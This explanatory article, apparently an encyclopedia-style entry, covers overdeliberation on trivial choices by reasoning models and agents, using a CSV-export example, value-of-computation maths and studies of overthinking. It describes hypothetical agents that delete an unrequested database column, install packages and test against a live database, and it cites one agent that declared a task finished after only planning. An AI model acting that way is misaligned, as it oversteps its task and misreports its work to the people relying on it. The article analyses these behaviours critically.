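# Overdeliberation on trivial choices in reasoning models, and the use of cheap defaults

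## What it means to overthink a trivial choice

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. On a hard problem, the extra writing can be worthwhile. On a small one, it can continue long after it could improve the choice, most plainly when every reasonable option would do, as with the name of a file. Overdeliberation means spending more thought, checking or questions on a choice than a better decision could justify. One remedy is a cheap default, which is an option fixed in advance, or found with almost no effort, that the model takes unless there is a reason not to.

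Suppose a programmer who runs a small web application asks an AI system to add a CSV export, a button that lets people download a table as a plain text file of comma-separated values. The job is routine but involves three decisions. The file needs a name, and `export.csv`, `orders.csv` and `orders_export.csv` would all work. Two free software libraries can write the format, and both are actively maintained and handle awkward cases such as an address that contains a comma. The database also has an old column, `legacy_notes`, that nothing in the application's code appears to read. A single command would delete the column, which would otherwise clutter the export.

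The file name and the library are trivial choices because the difference between the best and the worst acceptable option matters less than the time it takes to compare them. The file name is also an indifferent choice, because no acceptable name is better than another for the programmer. One library might write the file a few milliseconds faster than another, but finding that out would take minutes and nobody would notice the gain. Deleting the column is not trivial, because the data may be impossible to recover, another program (a monthly report, say) may still depend on it, and the programmer never asked for the deletion. The command that deletes it is hardly longer than the file name, so the size of an action is a poor guide to its consequences.

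### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) describes this output as a step-by-step trace of work on a task, and warns that "reasoning" should not be taken literally, just as the term "artificial neural network" does not mean that the network literally works like a brain. OpenAI's o1 popularized the idea in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later.

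Language models produce text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Thinking tokens are the ones a model produces while reasoning. They take time to generate, and providers bill them like other output, even when the user sees only a summary of them or nothing.

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool (to open a file, run a command or query a database), reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. The full record of reasoning, actions and results on one task is its trajectory. The trajectory for the CSV job might have forty steps, with the decisions about the file name, the library and the old column somewhere in the middle. The same model reasons about the file name and the column under the same instructions, and nothing in the loop marks the first decision as minor or the second as major.

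Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, usually ranging from low to max, that controls how much the model thinks and checks its work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, came in three sizes with roughly five or six settings each, according to Raschka. A single setting often covers a whole request, even though the decisions within that request can need very different amounts of thought.

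In the CSV job, a model that overdeliberates might list seven possible file names, weigh hyphens against underscores, consider whether adding the date would make repeated downloads pile up, search the project for other file names, and return to the first name on its list. It might then deal with the column in one line. The total amount of thinking could be reasonable for the task, but most of it went to the file name instead of the column.

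### Three situations under one word

Researchers mostly write about overthinking in general, not just about trivial choices. They use the word for reasoning that continues without improving the result, or makes it worse. It covers three different situations: an easy question with one right answer, a choice among equally good options, and a request with missing information.

The CSV job includes easy questions with one right answer, such as which content type the server should give the download. The standard label for CSV is `text/csv`, and once the model has that, further reasoning adds nothing. Overthinking can be defined precisely for such questions because their correct answers are known, which both of the following definitions require. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) finds the shortest measured portion of a model's reasoning,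 counted from the start, that yields the highest measured accuracy, and counts any thinking tokens beyond it as overthinking. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) instead counts from the point where the correct answer first becomes recoverable from the reasoning, and separates harmful overthinking from overthinking that is merely verbose.

When several options are equally good, any of them is a correct answer. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, explains a distinction that the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew between choosing and picking. People choose when a difference in their preferences determines what they take, and they pick when they are indifferent and have no reason to take one option over another. Sunstein thinks people pick often, and that picking has big advantages over choosing because it is easier and simpler.

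In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of candies that all look identical. You may take one, and you would rather have one than none. You have a good reason to take a candy but no reason to take one rather than another, so if choosing means choosing for a reason, you can't rationally choose among them. An agent told to find the best file name is in a similar position, except that it can always generate more considerations, such as that a date helps with sorting or that a short name is easier to type, without settling the choice.

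She warns that "small" decisions, which she calls small because the preferences are symmetrical, can concern important things. Suppose the agent must copy the database before a risky change, and two equally reliable backup servers are available. It does not matter which server holds the copy, even though making the copy matters a great deal. A choice is trivial when its acceptable options differ little in value, so a trivial choice can turn up in the middle of serious work.

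A request with missing information can look just like a choice that doesn't matter in the model's reasoning. Suppose the programmer asked for an export of "the orders", and the application stores both drafts and completed orders. The choice between the two readings matters because the programmer has one of them in mind, but they may seem equally plausible to the model, as two file names would. If nothing in the request or the code favours either reading, the model can get the missing fact by asking the programmer, but not by reasoning further.

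A reasoning model overthinks a trivial choice when it deliberates more than it needs to between options that are equally good or nearly so, such as which file name or library to use. Most published evidence concerns easy questions with a right answer. It still bears on trivial choices, because the same models produce the reasoning and the useful part of the thinking ends early in both cases. Choosing a file name can be treated as a limiting case. If any acceptable name counts as correct, accuracy is already perfect before the first thinking token, and all of the deliberation is excess.

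The analogy with easy questions is imperfect because a model can often check its answer to an easy question, by running a test or redoing a sum, and stop if the check passes, but no check can confirm that `orders.csv` is the right name. A method that stops a model once it has found the answer may therefore do little for a choice that has no correct answer. Evidence about missing information matters because an agent that picks quickly has to distinguish a detail nobody cares about from one that the user cares about but forgot to mention.

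### Fredkin's paradox and Buridan's ass

The difficulty of choosing between equally good options long predates language models. Fredkin's paradox states that the closer two options are in attractiveness, the harder it can be to choose between them, and the less the choice can matter. Anyone who thinks longer about harder choices will therefore tend to spend the most time on those that don't need it.

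The remark appears in Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, in a one-page section titled *Fashion and Style*. Minsky credits it to his associate Edward Fredkin and writes that it "seems important enough to deserve a name". That wording suggests he was naming it there, so this page is probably the first printed source.

Minsky asked why people like things that have no evident use. Chair legs work equally well square or round, yet people furnish their rooms in consistent styles. He argues that people use rules of style to choose when ordinary reasons cancel out, and that these rules save work. He suggests making each arbitrary choice the same way as before, which saves more work the harder the decision is. This closely resembles satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. But he adds that people should stop reasoning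 only when they are fairly sure that more of it would waste time.

The paradox holds because similar options take more work to tell apart, while choosing the worse one matters less. Suppose the agent compares the two CSV libraries by timing them, and repeated timings of the same library typically vary by *σ*. To detect a true difference *d* between the libraries, the agent needs a number of timings roughly proportional to (*σ*/*d*)². Halving *d* quadruples the work and halves the loss from choosing the slower library. As *d* approaches zero, the work needed to identify the better library grows without limit and the benefit vanishes. The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from further thought minus the value of the resources that thought uses. Here it turns negative well before the comparison is finished.

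Fredkin's remark is about options that seem equally attractive, and picking quickly between them is safe only when there is good reason to trust that they are equal. Options can also seem equal because nobody has looked closely. For example, a model might see keeping the old column and deleting it as evenly balanced, because keeping it is cautious and deleting it is tidy, when the two choices actually differ greatly because of facts outside the code.

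Buridan's ass is the extreme case of this difficulty, in which the options are exactly equal. A hungry donkey stands midway between two equally tempting piles of hay, has no reason to choose one over the other, and starves. The donkey is named after John Buridan, a philosopher in fourteenth-century Paris, but the story does not seem to be his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan*, the example is nowhere in his writings, and versions of it go back at least to Aristotle, who imagined a man exactly as hungry as he is thirsty, stuck between food and drink. The donkey had Buridan's name by 1597, based on a Latin logic text cited in the encyclopedia's *Notes to John Buridan*. That was about eighty years before Spinoza completed the *Ethics*, which also mentions the animal.

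According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best explanation of the name "Buridan's ass" is that later critics were mocking Buridan's theory of free choice. He held that when it is uncertain which option is better, the will can defer the choice for further consideration. A donkey with that freedom could keep deferring until it starved. But the joke leaves out Buridan's condition that the will can defer only if the intellect judges further consideration to be good. It is hard to see how the intellect could judge this for a starving animal between two identical piles of hay. An agent considering file names for the third time also has to decide whether further consideration is any good, which is much easier than deciding which name is best.

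*Buridan's Principle*, a paper the computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in December 1984, presents the donkey's dilemma as the classical form of computing's arbiter problem. A circuit must decide which of two signals came first, and if they arrive almost together, it can stay undecided for longer than any limit set in advance. Lamport argues that donkeys don't starve this way in practice because the chance of one standing in exactly the right spot is infinitesimal.

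That explanation is less reassuring in software, where near-ties are common because developers build competing libraries for the same job and a file can have almost any name. Even so, a language model is unlikely to stay stuck, since models usually select each token with some randomness, which breaks exact ties, and operators can cap the length of the output. An agent still faces the milder problem that Fredkin described, in which it does decide, but late and after using extra computation.

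### What overdeliberation can cost

The financial cost of overthinking is its easiest effect to calculate. Suppose a model writes 3,000 thinking tokens about the file name, at 15 dollars per million tokens and 50 tokens per second. Choosing the name then costs 4.5 cents and takes a minute. Twenty such choices in one task cost 90 cents and take twenty minutes. For one programmer, only the wait is significant, but a company that runs a thousand such tasks a day would pay 900 dollars a day.

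An agent can use few tokens on a trivial choice and still waste the user's attention. If it stops to ask which file name the programmer prefers, it shifts the deliberation to a person whose time is more valuable. Defending its choice of library in four paragraphs also wastes the user's attention, though less of it. Someone who gets many such questions may also start approving them without reading, and then agree to delete an old column as quickly as they would agree to hyphens in a file name.

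Longer deliberation can also produce a worse answer. An agent that keeps finding small faults in both libraries might write its own CSV code to avoid depending on either, and then mishandle the address that contains a comma. An agent may also take unwanted actions, because its reasoning leads to commands. To settle the comparison, it might install both libraries, change the project's configuration, and run a speed test against the live database. It might also delete `legacy_notes` while looking for the tidiest set of columns. That deletion would be a risky escalation, in which a small choice or obstacle leads an agent to an action that is drastic, hard to reverse or outside its task.

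The token count alone determines how much money and time long deliberation takes. It takes experiments to find out whether long deliberation also makes answers worse or actions riskier, and how often. In some cases, short deliberation could be worse, since an agent that thinks about the old column for only two seconds can also delete it.

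## How to judge how much thought a choice deserves

Further thought is worthwhile only if it could change the decision, and only if the change would be enough of an improvement to justify the extra tokens and time. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a formula in the late 1980s. They studied metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason, and used it to build programs that play board games. An agent can use the same formula to decide when to stop comparing CSV libraries, if someone can roughly estimate the numbers it requires.

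### The value of computation

Suppose an agent can either act now or first carry out some piece of thinking, *c*. The value of that computation is

VOC(*c*) = E[*U*(*a*₁)] − E[*U*(*a*₀)] − cost(*c*)

Here *a*₀ is the action that looks best now, and *a*₁ is the action that will look best after the thinking, which may be the same one. *U* is utility, a number for how good the result is for the person served, which can be measured in dollars for the CSV job. E is the expected value, an average over everything the thinking might reveal, weighted by likelihood. The cost covers the tokens and the time someone spends waiting for them.

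Both actions have to be valued using what the agent will know afterwards, as *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) puts it in restating Russell and Wefald's terms. Suppose the agent reads some documentation and learns that both libraries are slower than it had assumed. Its estimate of the library it was going to use falls, but the reading did no harm. Judging both actions by the later beliefs avoids counting that fall as a loss caused by the reading.

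If more thinking could not change the agent's choice, *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the same action and only the cost term remains. The agent may well switch file names, say from `orders.csv` to `orders_export.csv`, but neither name is better for the programmer, so the first two terms cancel and the value of computation is negative from the first token.

Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) describes the resulting stopping rule. A program keeps running the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then makes its move. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to language models.

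A piece of thinking may be useless alone but useful as the first of several. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore counts the benefit of continuing in the best way after *c* and subtracts a penalty for the whole sequence. This value is hard to calculate, so many programs consider only the next computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that this shortcut tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

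Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, found the one-step assumption untenable in general, but their Othello program that used it still soundly beat a standard search that scored positions the same way. In Russell's later version, the program won six games to two against a standard search six moves deep, and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Those counts overstate the saving because they leave out the effort of deciding which positions to examine. Othello also differs from a choice between equally good names because some moves are better than others.

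### A break-even for the two libraries

To apply the formula to the library choice, we need to estimate how much the two options might differ in value. Suppose that, for this one export, the difference follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ* = $0.50. The mean is 0 because the agent has no idea which library is better. With this standard deviation, the gap is probably under 50 cents and rarely over a dollar.

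Call the library the agent would take now A, and let *D* be the value of B minus the value of A. An agent that knew *D* exactly would switch to B whenever *D* was positive, and would gain *D* by doing so. Otherwise it would keep A and gain nothing. The average gain is

E[max(*D*, 0)] = *σ*/√(2π) ≈ 0.4*σ* ≈ $0.20

So knowing for certain which library is better is worth 20 cents. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 20 cents buys 8,000 tokens. If the programmer is also waiting, at a cost of $33.54 an hour, and the model writes 80 tokens a second, the wait adds about $116 per million tokens. Waiting then makes up most of the total cost of about $141 per million, and the break-even point falls to about 1,400 tokens, or 18 seconds.

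The figure of 1,400 tokens is an upper limit rather than a recommended amount, because no amount of thinking delivers perfect knowledge. Hay and colleagues prove more generally that, under the best possible policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. This limit applies to the average, so even an ideal reasoner can exceed it in a particular case if the evidence keeps cancelling out.

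A more realistic agent takes several quick looks at the libraries. Suppose each look costs 200 tokens, or 2.8 cents at the full price, and gives a reading of *D* with an error whose standard deviation is also $0.50. The first look is worth 14 cents, five times its cost. About two times in three, the agent then favours one library by more than 15 cents, and a second look would cost more than it is worth. If the first reading is close to zero, a second look is worth up to 8 cents, so the agent should take it.

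Even if every look finds the libraries level, each one narrows the range in which *D* could lie, so the next look is worth less. The sixth is worth 3.1 cents and the seventh 2.7, which is slightly less than it costs. The agent should therefore stop after six looks and 1,200 tokens. It won't know which library is better, but it doesn't need to, because any remaining difference is likely to be small, as in Fredkin's paradox.

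The arithmetic counts only the tokens that the agent writes, not those it reads. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded eight models on 500 programming tasks and found that input accounted for most of the cost, because an agent feeds its accumulated context back into the model at every round. If an agent opens the documentation of both libraries, those pages add to the bill when it first reads them and again, at a discount, on each later step. A comparison that involves tools therefore reaches break-even sooner than the number of reasoning tokens suggests.

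Repetition changes the answer far more than any of these refinements. Suppose the company will run 1,000 exports with whichever library the agent picks, and the difference between the libraries is the same each time. Knowing for certain which library is better is then worth about $200. That would pay for 1.4 million tokens (nearly five hours of output) with somebody waiting, or 8 million with nobody waiting. The choice is no longer trivial, and a proper speed test of both libraries would cost little by comparison. The $200 figure applies only if the company can't change its first pick. If it could switch after ten exports, it could still recover most of the $200 later, so there would be less reason for a long comparison at the start.

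### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

The calculation above assumes a standard deviation of $0.50, which the agent has to estimate. If it spends 2,000 tokens working out how much the libraries might differ, it has passed the break-even point before it starts comparing them. It could first consider whether the estimate is worth making, but that takes tokens too.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe this regress formally. An agent that ignores the cost of thinking looks for the policy *π* with the highest utility *U*(*π*). An agent that accounts for it maximises *U*(*π*) − *C*(*π*), where *C* is the cost of evaluating the policy. But if we call that difference *U*′(*π*), the agent is again maximising a function without accounting for the cost of doing so. Subtracting that cost gives *U*″, and so on without end. They add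 that each new problem is typically harder than the last.

The objection is sound, but it shows only that no agent can find the optimal amount of thought by thinking about it. An agent could still do better with a rough judgement than with none. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) takes roughly this position. Perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because it uses more computation to reach the same solution, but some metareasoning can do better than either. An agent therefore needs a way to make the rough judgement without starting another deliberation.

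The simplest way to judge how much thought a choice deserves is a short, fixed test. The agent asks the same few questions about every choice, so it never has to deliberate about whether to run the test. Suppose the test takes 100 tokens and the agent would otherwise spend 3,000 tokens on a file name. The test saves as many tokens as it uses if it prevents one such deliberation every 30 times it runs. It will sometimes give the wrong answer, and the agent won't think further at the time to catch the error, so the designer has to choose questions whose errors mostly do little harm.

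This moves the hard thinking from the agent to its designer, as Russell and Subramanian recommend in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. Designers can then take their time optimising the program, instead of having the agent optimise each decision. They illustrate the approach with an automated mail sorter, whose environment is well defined. Nobody can calculate the best program in the same way for a language model, which meets every kind of task, but the argument for settling the rule beforehand still applies.

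Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that people almost never work out how long to think about a decision, because evolution, learning and childhood development have already given them a rule that suits most cases. Their equation for the best rule has the same form as the value of computation (the utility of the result minus a penalty for the computation used to reach it), but they treat finding the rule as a problem solved through experience rather than during each decision. A model could learn such a rule in training.

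They acknowledge that this reply has limits. A separate rule for every situation would take too many resources, so a mind needs some way to select among its rules, and they allow that it may need heuristics for choosing heuristics. That brings back the regress, although a short one. Learned rules also don't always lead to the right amount of thought. In experiments with tasks such as judging whether more dots were moving left or right, people gathered more evidence before answering than the best policy would have, even though the questions had right answers and speed was rewarded.

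The last reply is to give up optimisation. A satisficing agent never compares the best option with the second best, so it doesn't need to know what that comparison would be worth. Ortega and colleagues describe a version in which the agent draws options at random, weighted by what it already knows, and takes the first one that is good enough. The effort depends on the share of options that would pass, not on the total number, so the agent would find a file name as quickly among seventy candidates as among seven if the same share were acceptable.

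If the agent has to work out what counts as good enough, the regress returns. Sometimes the task sets the standard. A file name, for example, has to be valid, unused and recognisable to the person who downloads the file. The standard for a library is less obvious, and an agent that sets it carelessly might accept one with a known security flaw. Satisficing doesn't fully remove the regress in cases like this, so the agent also needs the fixed test.

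### A short test of triviality

Five questions do most of the work, and each of them stands in for part of the formula.

The first factor is how much the outcomes of the acceptable options could differ. This is the standard deviation in the worked example, and a rough guess (cents, dollars or thousands of dollars) is enough. The second is whether somebody could reverse the choice, and how much time or money that would take. Being able to reverse a choice limits the loss. If renaming the file takes the programmer 30 seconds, the loss from a bad name is about 28 cents of the programmer's time, plus any annoyance before the change.

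The third question is whether the choice will be repeated, because repetition multiplies the stakes, as it did when 20 cents became $200. The fourth is who else the result will affect. When it affects other people, the stakes are higher and the agent's estimate of those stakes is less reliable, since the agent has heard only from the person who gave it the task.

The fifth question is whether the user has a known preference. If so, the agent should follow it without further deliberation. If the user probably has a preference that the agent can't find, as with the export of "the orders", the choice isn't trivial, and whether to interrupt the user to ask depends on further considerations.

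A choice is trivial if it is easy to reverse, no unknown preference is likely to matter, and its possible outcomes differ little in value even after accounting for repetition and effects on other people. An agent that can't tell whether an action is reversible should treat it as irreversible. Applying these criteria to the three decisions in the CSV job gives the following results.

| Question | File name | Library | Deleting `legacy_notes` |
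|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the outcomes? | No real difference | About 50 cents | From a tidier table to lost records |
| Can somebody reverse it? | Yes, in one line | Yes, with some rewriting | Only from a backup, if there is one |
| How often does it repeat? | At every download, with no difference each time | Once, unless it becomes the company's standard | Once |
| Who else meets the result? | Anyone who downloads the file | Programmers who maintain the code | Unknown, perhaps the readers of a monthly report |
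| Is there a known preference? | Follow the pattern of existing exports, if any | Use a library the project already has, if any | The programmer asked for an export, not a deletion |
| Verdict | Trivial: pick | Trivial: pick, after one look at most | Not trivial |

A choice with large stakes can still have an obvious answer, and then the agent doesn't need to think about it for long. Suppose deleting the column would make the table tidier, which is worth a dollar, but there is a 1% chance that something still needs the data, which would mean a loss of $5,000. Deleting the column then has an expected value of about minus $49, and leaving it alone has a value of zero. Even if the agent could find out for certain whether anything needs the data, it would gain at most a dollar over leaving the column alone. It should therefore leave the column where it is and perhaps mention it to the programmer.

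The test has a serious weakness because it relies on the agent's own beliefs, which can be wrong. Suppose the agent searches the application, finds nothing that reads `legacy_notes`, and concludes that nothing does. But the monthly report reads the column, and it runs from another program that the search couldn't reach. The agent now estimates that deletion is worth a dollar and has no chance of causing a loss, so the outcomes look close together. Calculating the value of computation doesn't help, because the agent uses the same beliefs to calculate it. If the agent is certain that nobody uses the column, checking for other users has no value under the formula, even though only that check would correct the mistake.

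File names can matter more than they appear to in the same way. Suppose an accountant's script downloads a file called exactly `orders.csv` each week. If the agent names the file `orders_export.csv`, the script won't find it, which disrupts the accounts. An agent that answered all five questions honestly would still have called the choice trivial.

Some of these errors do more harm than others. When the accountant complains, the programmer can rename the file and the error has caused only an irritating morning, but deleting a column can't be undone. Reversibility should therefore count for more than the spread of outcomes, and a choice should fail the test for being irreversible alone. An agent can usually tell from a command that it destroys data, but it may have to look elsewhere to judge the spread of outcomes. The test will then let through some choices that matter, but mistakes in most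 of them can be repaired.

### Whether models can make this judgement

Even with a fixed test, an agent relies on the model to answer the test's questions. Two studies from 2026 come close to measuring how well models assess a task. Both used programming tasks with an automatic check for success, so their findings concern work that has a right answer. Neither study included a choice among equally good options.

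Bai and colleagues asked eight models to forecast how many tokens they would use on each of 500 real software problems. Each model could look through the code first and had to break the job into stages, following a worked example. The forecasts were poor. The highest correlation with actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output tokens, and every model tended to guess too low. Correlations rose with each newer Claude Sonnet model in the study, so later models may do better. But the improvement is limited by variation between runs, since the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest.

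The study also measured the cost of forecasting. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% of the task's cost. Forecasts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task, and they were not the best. An agent that spends that much on forecasting would save money by starting the task without a forecast.

Human judgement also predicted token use poorly. Experts had sorted the same problems by how long a professional developer would need, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the tokens used was only 0.32. Of the problems they rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. All these figures concern how many tokens an agent will use, not how many the task deserves. A model that habitually overdeliberates could predict its own token use perfectly and still use more than it needs.

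*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) deals more directly with how much effort a task deserves. In its motivating example, an agent is told to replace the second of two email icons on a web page with the markup of the first. The agent may spend minutes rereading the project before changing two lines. The paper proposes a procedure called E3, for estimate, execute, expand. The agent first estimates how much of the project the task involves, then tries the smallest edit likely to work, and widens its search only if a check fails.

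The researchers' main test is a simulation of 121 edits that involves no language model. About a third of the edits concern one place in one file, a third concern several files, and a third also involve a place that a text search can't find. Every strategy in the simulation can make any edit once it has seen the right code, so strategies differ only in what they look at. The researchers also worked out the sequence of actions that completes each task with the least effort, so they can measure waste exactly, as the effort beyond that minimum divided by the minimum.

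E3 completed every task. It cost 85% less than a strategy that reads the whole project first, and 16% less than a stronger rival that searches for the relevant term, reads the files it finds and follows their connections. The second comparison is more informative, since the E3 paper describes the read-everything strategy as a deliberate worst case. Against the stronger rival, E3 was 45% cheaper on the simplest edits but more expensive on the hardest, where it paid for a failed first attempt. The read-everything strategy was most wasteful on the simplest tasks, costing about 23 times what was necessary. The paper acknowledges that this result follows largely from the strategy's design, because it reads everything even when a task requires very little reading.

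E3 saved money by estimating the size of each task with a simple rule that looks for certain words in the instruction and sometimes runs one search. The rule was right 85.1% of the time. Rewording the instructions to avoid those words reduced its accuracy to 66.9%, and it underestimated a third of the tasks. E3 still completed all of them, at an extra cost of 8.7%, because a failed check exposed each underestimate and the agent then widened its search. Without that last stage, and with the original wording, the success rate fell to 85.1%.

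The authors also tested E3 on a live model, GPT-4o, using five edits to a real software library and running each edit three times per version of the instructions. They changed only the instructions. One version told the model to be thorough, another gave it an ordinary working loop, and a third described E3. On average, E3 used 18% fewer tokens than the thorough version and 4% fewer than the ordinary one. On the two simplest edits, all three versions used about the same number of tokens, so asking the model to estimate first didn't help on the tasks where the simulation had predicted the largest savings. With only 15 runs per version, the 4% gap could easily be chance. GPT-4o is also an older model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it acts, so the trial provides little evidence about thinking tokens.

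The simulation is more useful for what it shows about errors. The word rule underestimated exactly those tasks whose instructions sounded local but that had a hidden dependency elsewhere. An agent looking at `legacy_notes` is in the same position. E3 recovered because the edit that failed its check had done no harm, so the agent still had everything it needed to try again. If the small first step is a deletion, the check can detect the mistake only after the loss.

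## How to measure whether a model is overthinking

Yin and Feng could measure the exact amount of waste because they knew the most efficient way to complete each simulated edit. Nobody knows the most efficient way for a language model to complete a real task, so researchers measure something easier to observe, such as the point at which a model first reaches the right answer.

The number of thinking tokens is the easiest thing to observe, since providers charge for them. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), thinking accounted for a median 94.7% of spending on generated tokens across runs that used reasoning. A high share doesn't show that any of the thinking was wasted, because a model that solves a hard equation and answers with one number will have a share close to 100%, as will a model that uses 3,000 tokens to choose a file name. To distinguish these cases, a measure has to compare the thinking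 a model did with the thinking it needed.

### Counting solutions after the first correct one

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first comprehensive attempt to measure overthinking. It counts how many times a model solves a problem within one response, where a solution is any stretch of text that states an answer. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, produced 13 solutions. The first was correct and took 39 tokens. The other twelve together took 862 tokens and included counting objects, converting the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and considering whether modular arithmetic might change the result.

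They then ran QwQ and another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of maths problems, from elementary-school word problems to high-school competition questions. A separate language model divided each response into solutions, and most responses contained two to four. Where a response reached the right answer at all, its first solution was already right more than 92% of the time. Their score for this, called outcome efficiency, is

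*ξ* = (1/*N*) Σ *σᵢ* · (*T̂ᵢ* / *Tᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of problems, *Tᵢ* is the number of tokens in the response to problem *i*, and *T̂ᵢ* is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. *σᵢ* is 1 if the response contains a correct solution and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3, the score is 39/901, or 4.3%. QwQ averaged 41.9% on the elementary problems and 52.3% on the competition problems, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 45.9% and 51.0%.

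Both models therefore wasted a larger share of their tokens on the easier set. A raw token count would not have shown this, because total length rose with difficulty. Within the competition set, QwQ wrote an average of 3.7 solutions per problem at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest, although the hard problems took more tokens.

The score counts everything after the first correct answer as waste, which is too strict. A model has no answer key to confirm its first solution, so one check may be worth the extra tokens. In up to 8% of the successful responses, the first solution was wrong and a later one was right. The score also mixes economy with accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B, a model without long reasoning, wrote one solution per problem, so its efficiency equaled its accuracy, 75.4% on the competition problems. It scored higher on efficiency than both reasoning models, even though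 QwQ solved 93.0% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.4%.

Chen, Xu and colleagues also measured process efficiency, the share of tokens that belong to solutions using a new line of reasoning. The 13 solutions to 2 + 3 used seven strategies, for a score of 35.8%. This measure needs no answer key, so in principle it would work when a model is choosing a file name. But it would count each first thought about hyphens, dates or sorting as useful, even though none of them can improve a choice between equally good names.

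### Finding the shortest sufficient reasoning

A model may be able to give the right answer before it writes one down, and counting solutions misses this. *Thinking Past the Answer*, from June 2026, looks for that earlier point. The researchers let a model finish its reasoning, split the text into steps at the line breaks, and test every partial version, including one with no reasoning. They end each version with a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which makes the model answer immediately. A second model extracts the answer, and the researchers compare it with the answer key. The shortest version that yields the right answer shows how much reasoning was sufficient.

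Reasoning that continues after a model could have answered correctly is verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right, since it only uses extra tokens and time. It is harmful overthinking if the model ends up with a wrong answer.

Five models that reason about images and text showed harmful overthinking on an average of about 10% of questions. The rates were higher for two text-only models, which were tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

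| Model and test | Accuracy at the natural end | Accuracy if stopped at the first correct point | Harmful overthinking | Average steps written | Average steps to the first correct point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

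Verbose overthinking also varied a lot between models. Among the five that handle images, DualMind-VLM, which was trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning, wrote roughly five unnecessary steps. R1-VL wrote about three times as many.

The rates of harmful overthinking probably include some lucky guesses. Testing a model at every step gives it many chances to be right, and a model that switches among four options will eventually reach the correct one by chance. The researchers reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, but harmful overthinking was more common on questions with free-form answers (24% against 11% of the questions the models solved at some point). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which leaves little room for luck, so the 33.3% is better evidence than the GPQA figures.

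In practice, nobody can stop a model at its first correct point, because finding that point requires the answer key. The researchers therefore tried stopping the model when its answer stayed the same for two steps in a row, which doesn't require the key. On the image questions, this cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. A team that tracked only tokens would have recorded a 70% reduction and missed the loss of reliability.

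A test of overthinking can avoid rewarding models that think too little by including questions where more thinking helps. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) has an easy part, which weighs accuracy against the number of thinking tokens used, and a hard part, which tests whether the model thinks enough. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either part is low. GPT-4.1, which uses no thinking tokens, scored 97.1% on the easy part and 21.7% on the hard part, for an overall score of 35.4.

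All these measures depend on questions with a right answer, and many of the questions are hard. When a model is choosing a file name, any valid name counts as correct, so the method in *Thinking Past the Answer* is no more informative than a plain token count.

### Scoring an agent's whole trajectory

An agent's reasoning is harder to assess because each step depends on what its tools have returned. In February 2025, Cuadron, Li and colleagues published *The Danger of Overthinking*, the first large study of overthinking in agents. They asked 19 models to fix real bugs from open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which automatic tests check each fix. They report 4,018 trajectories in the abstract but 3,908 in the results section.

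They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, which for these agents means the files, commands and test results. They found three patterns:

- **Analysis paralysis.** The agent makes longer and longer plans but carries out little of them. One agent had to add a command-line option, wrote about twenty planning steps, and declared the task finished.
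- **Rogue actions.** After an error, the agent issues several connected actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked. The term here describes the order of actions, not whether they are dangerous.
- **Premature disengagement.** The agent ends the task because it predicts that its fix works, or that it can't find one, without checking. One agent gave up as soon as it learned that a file was missing.

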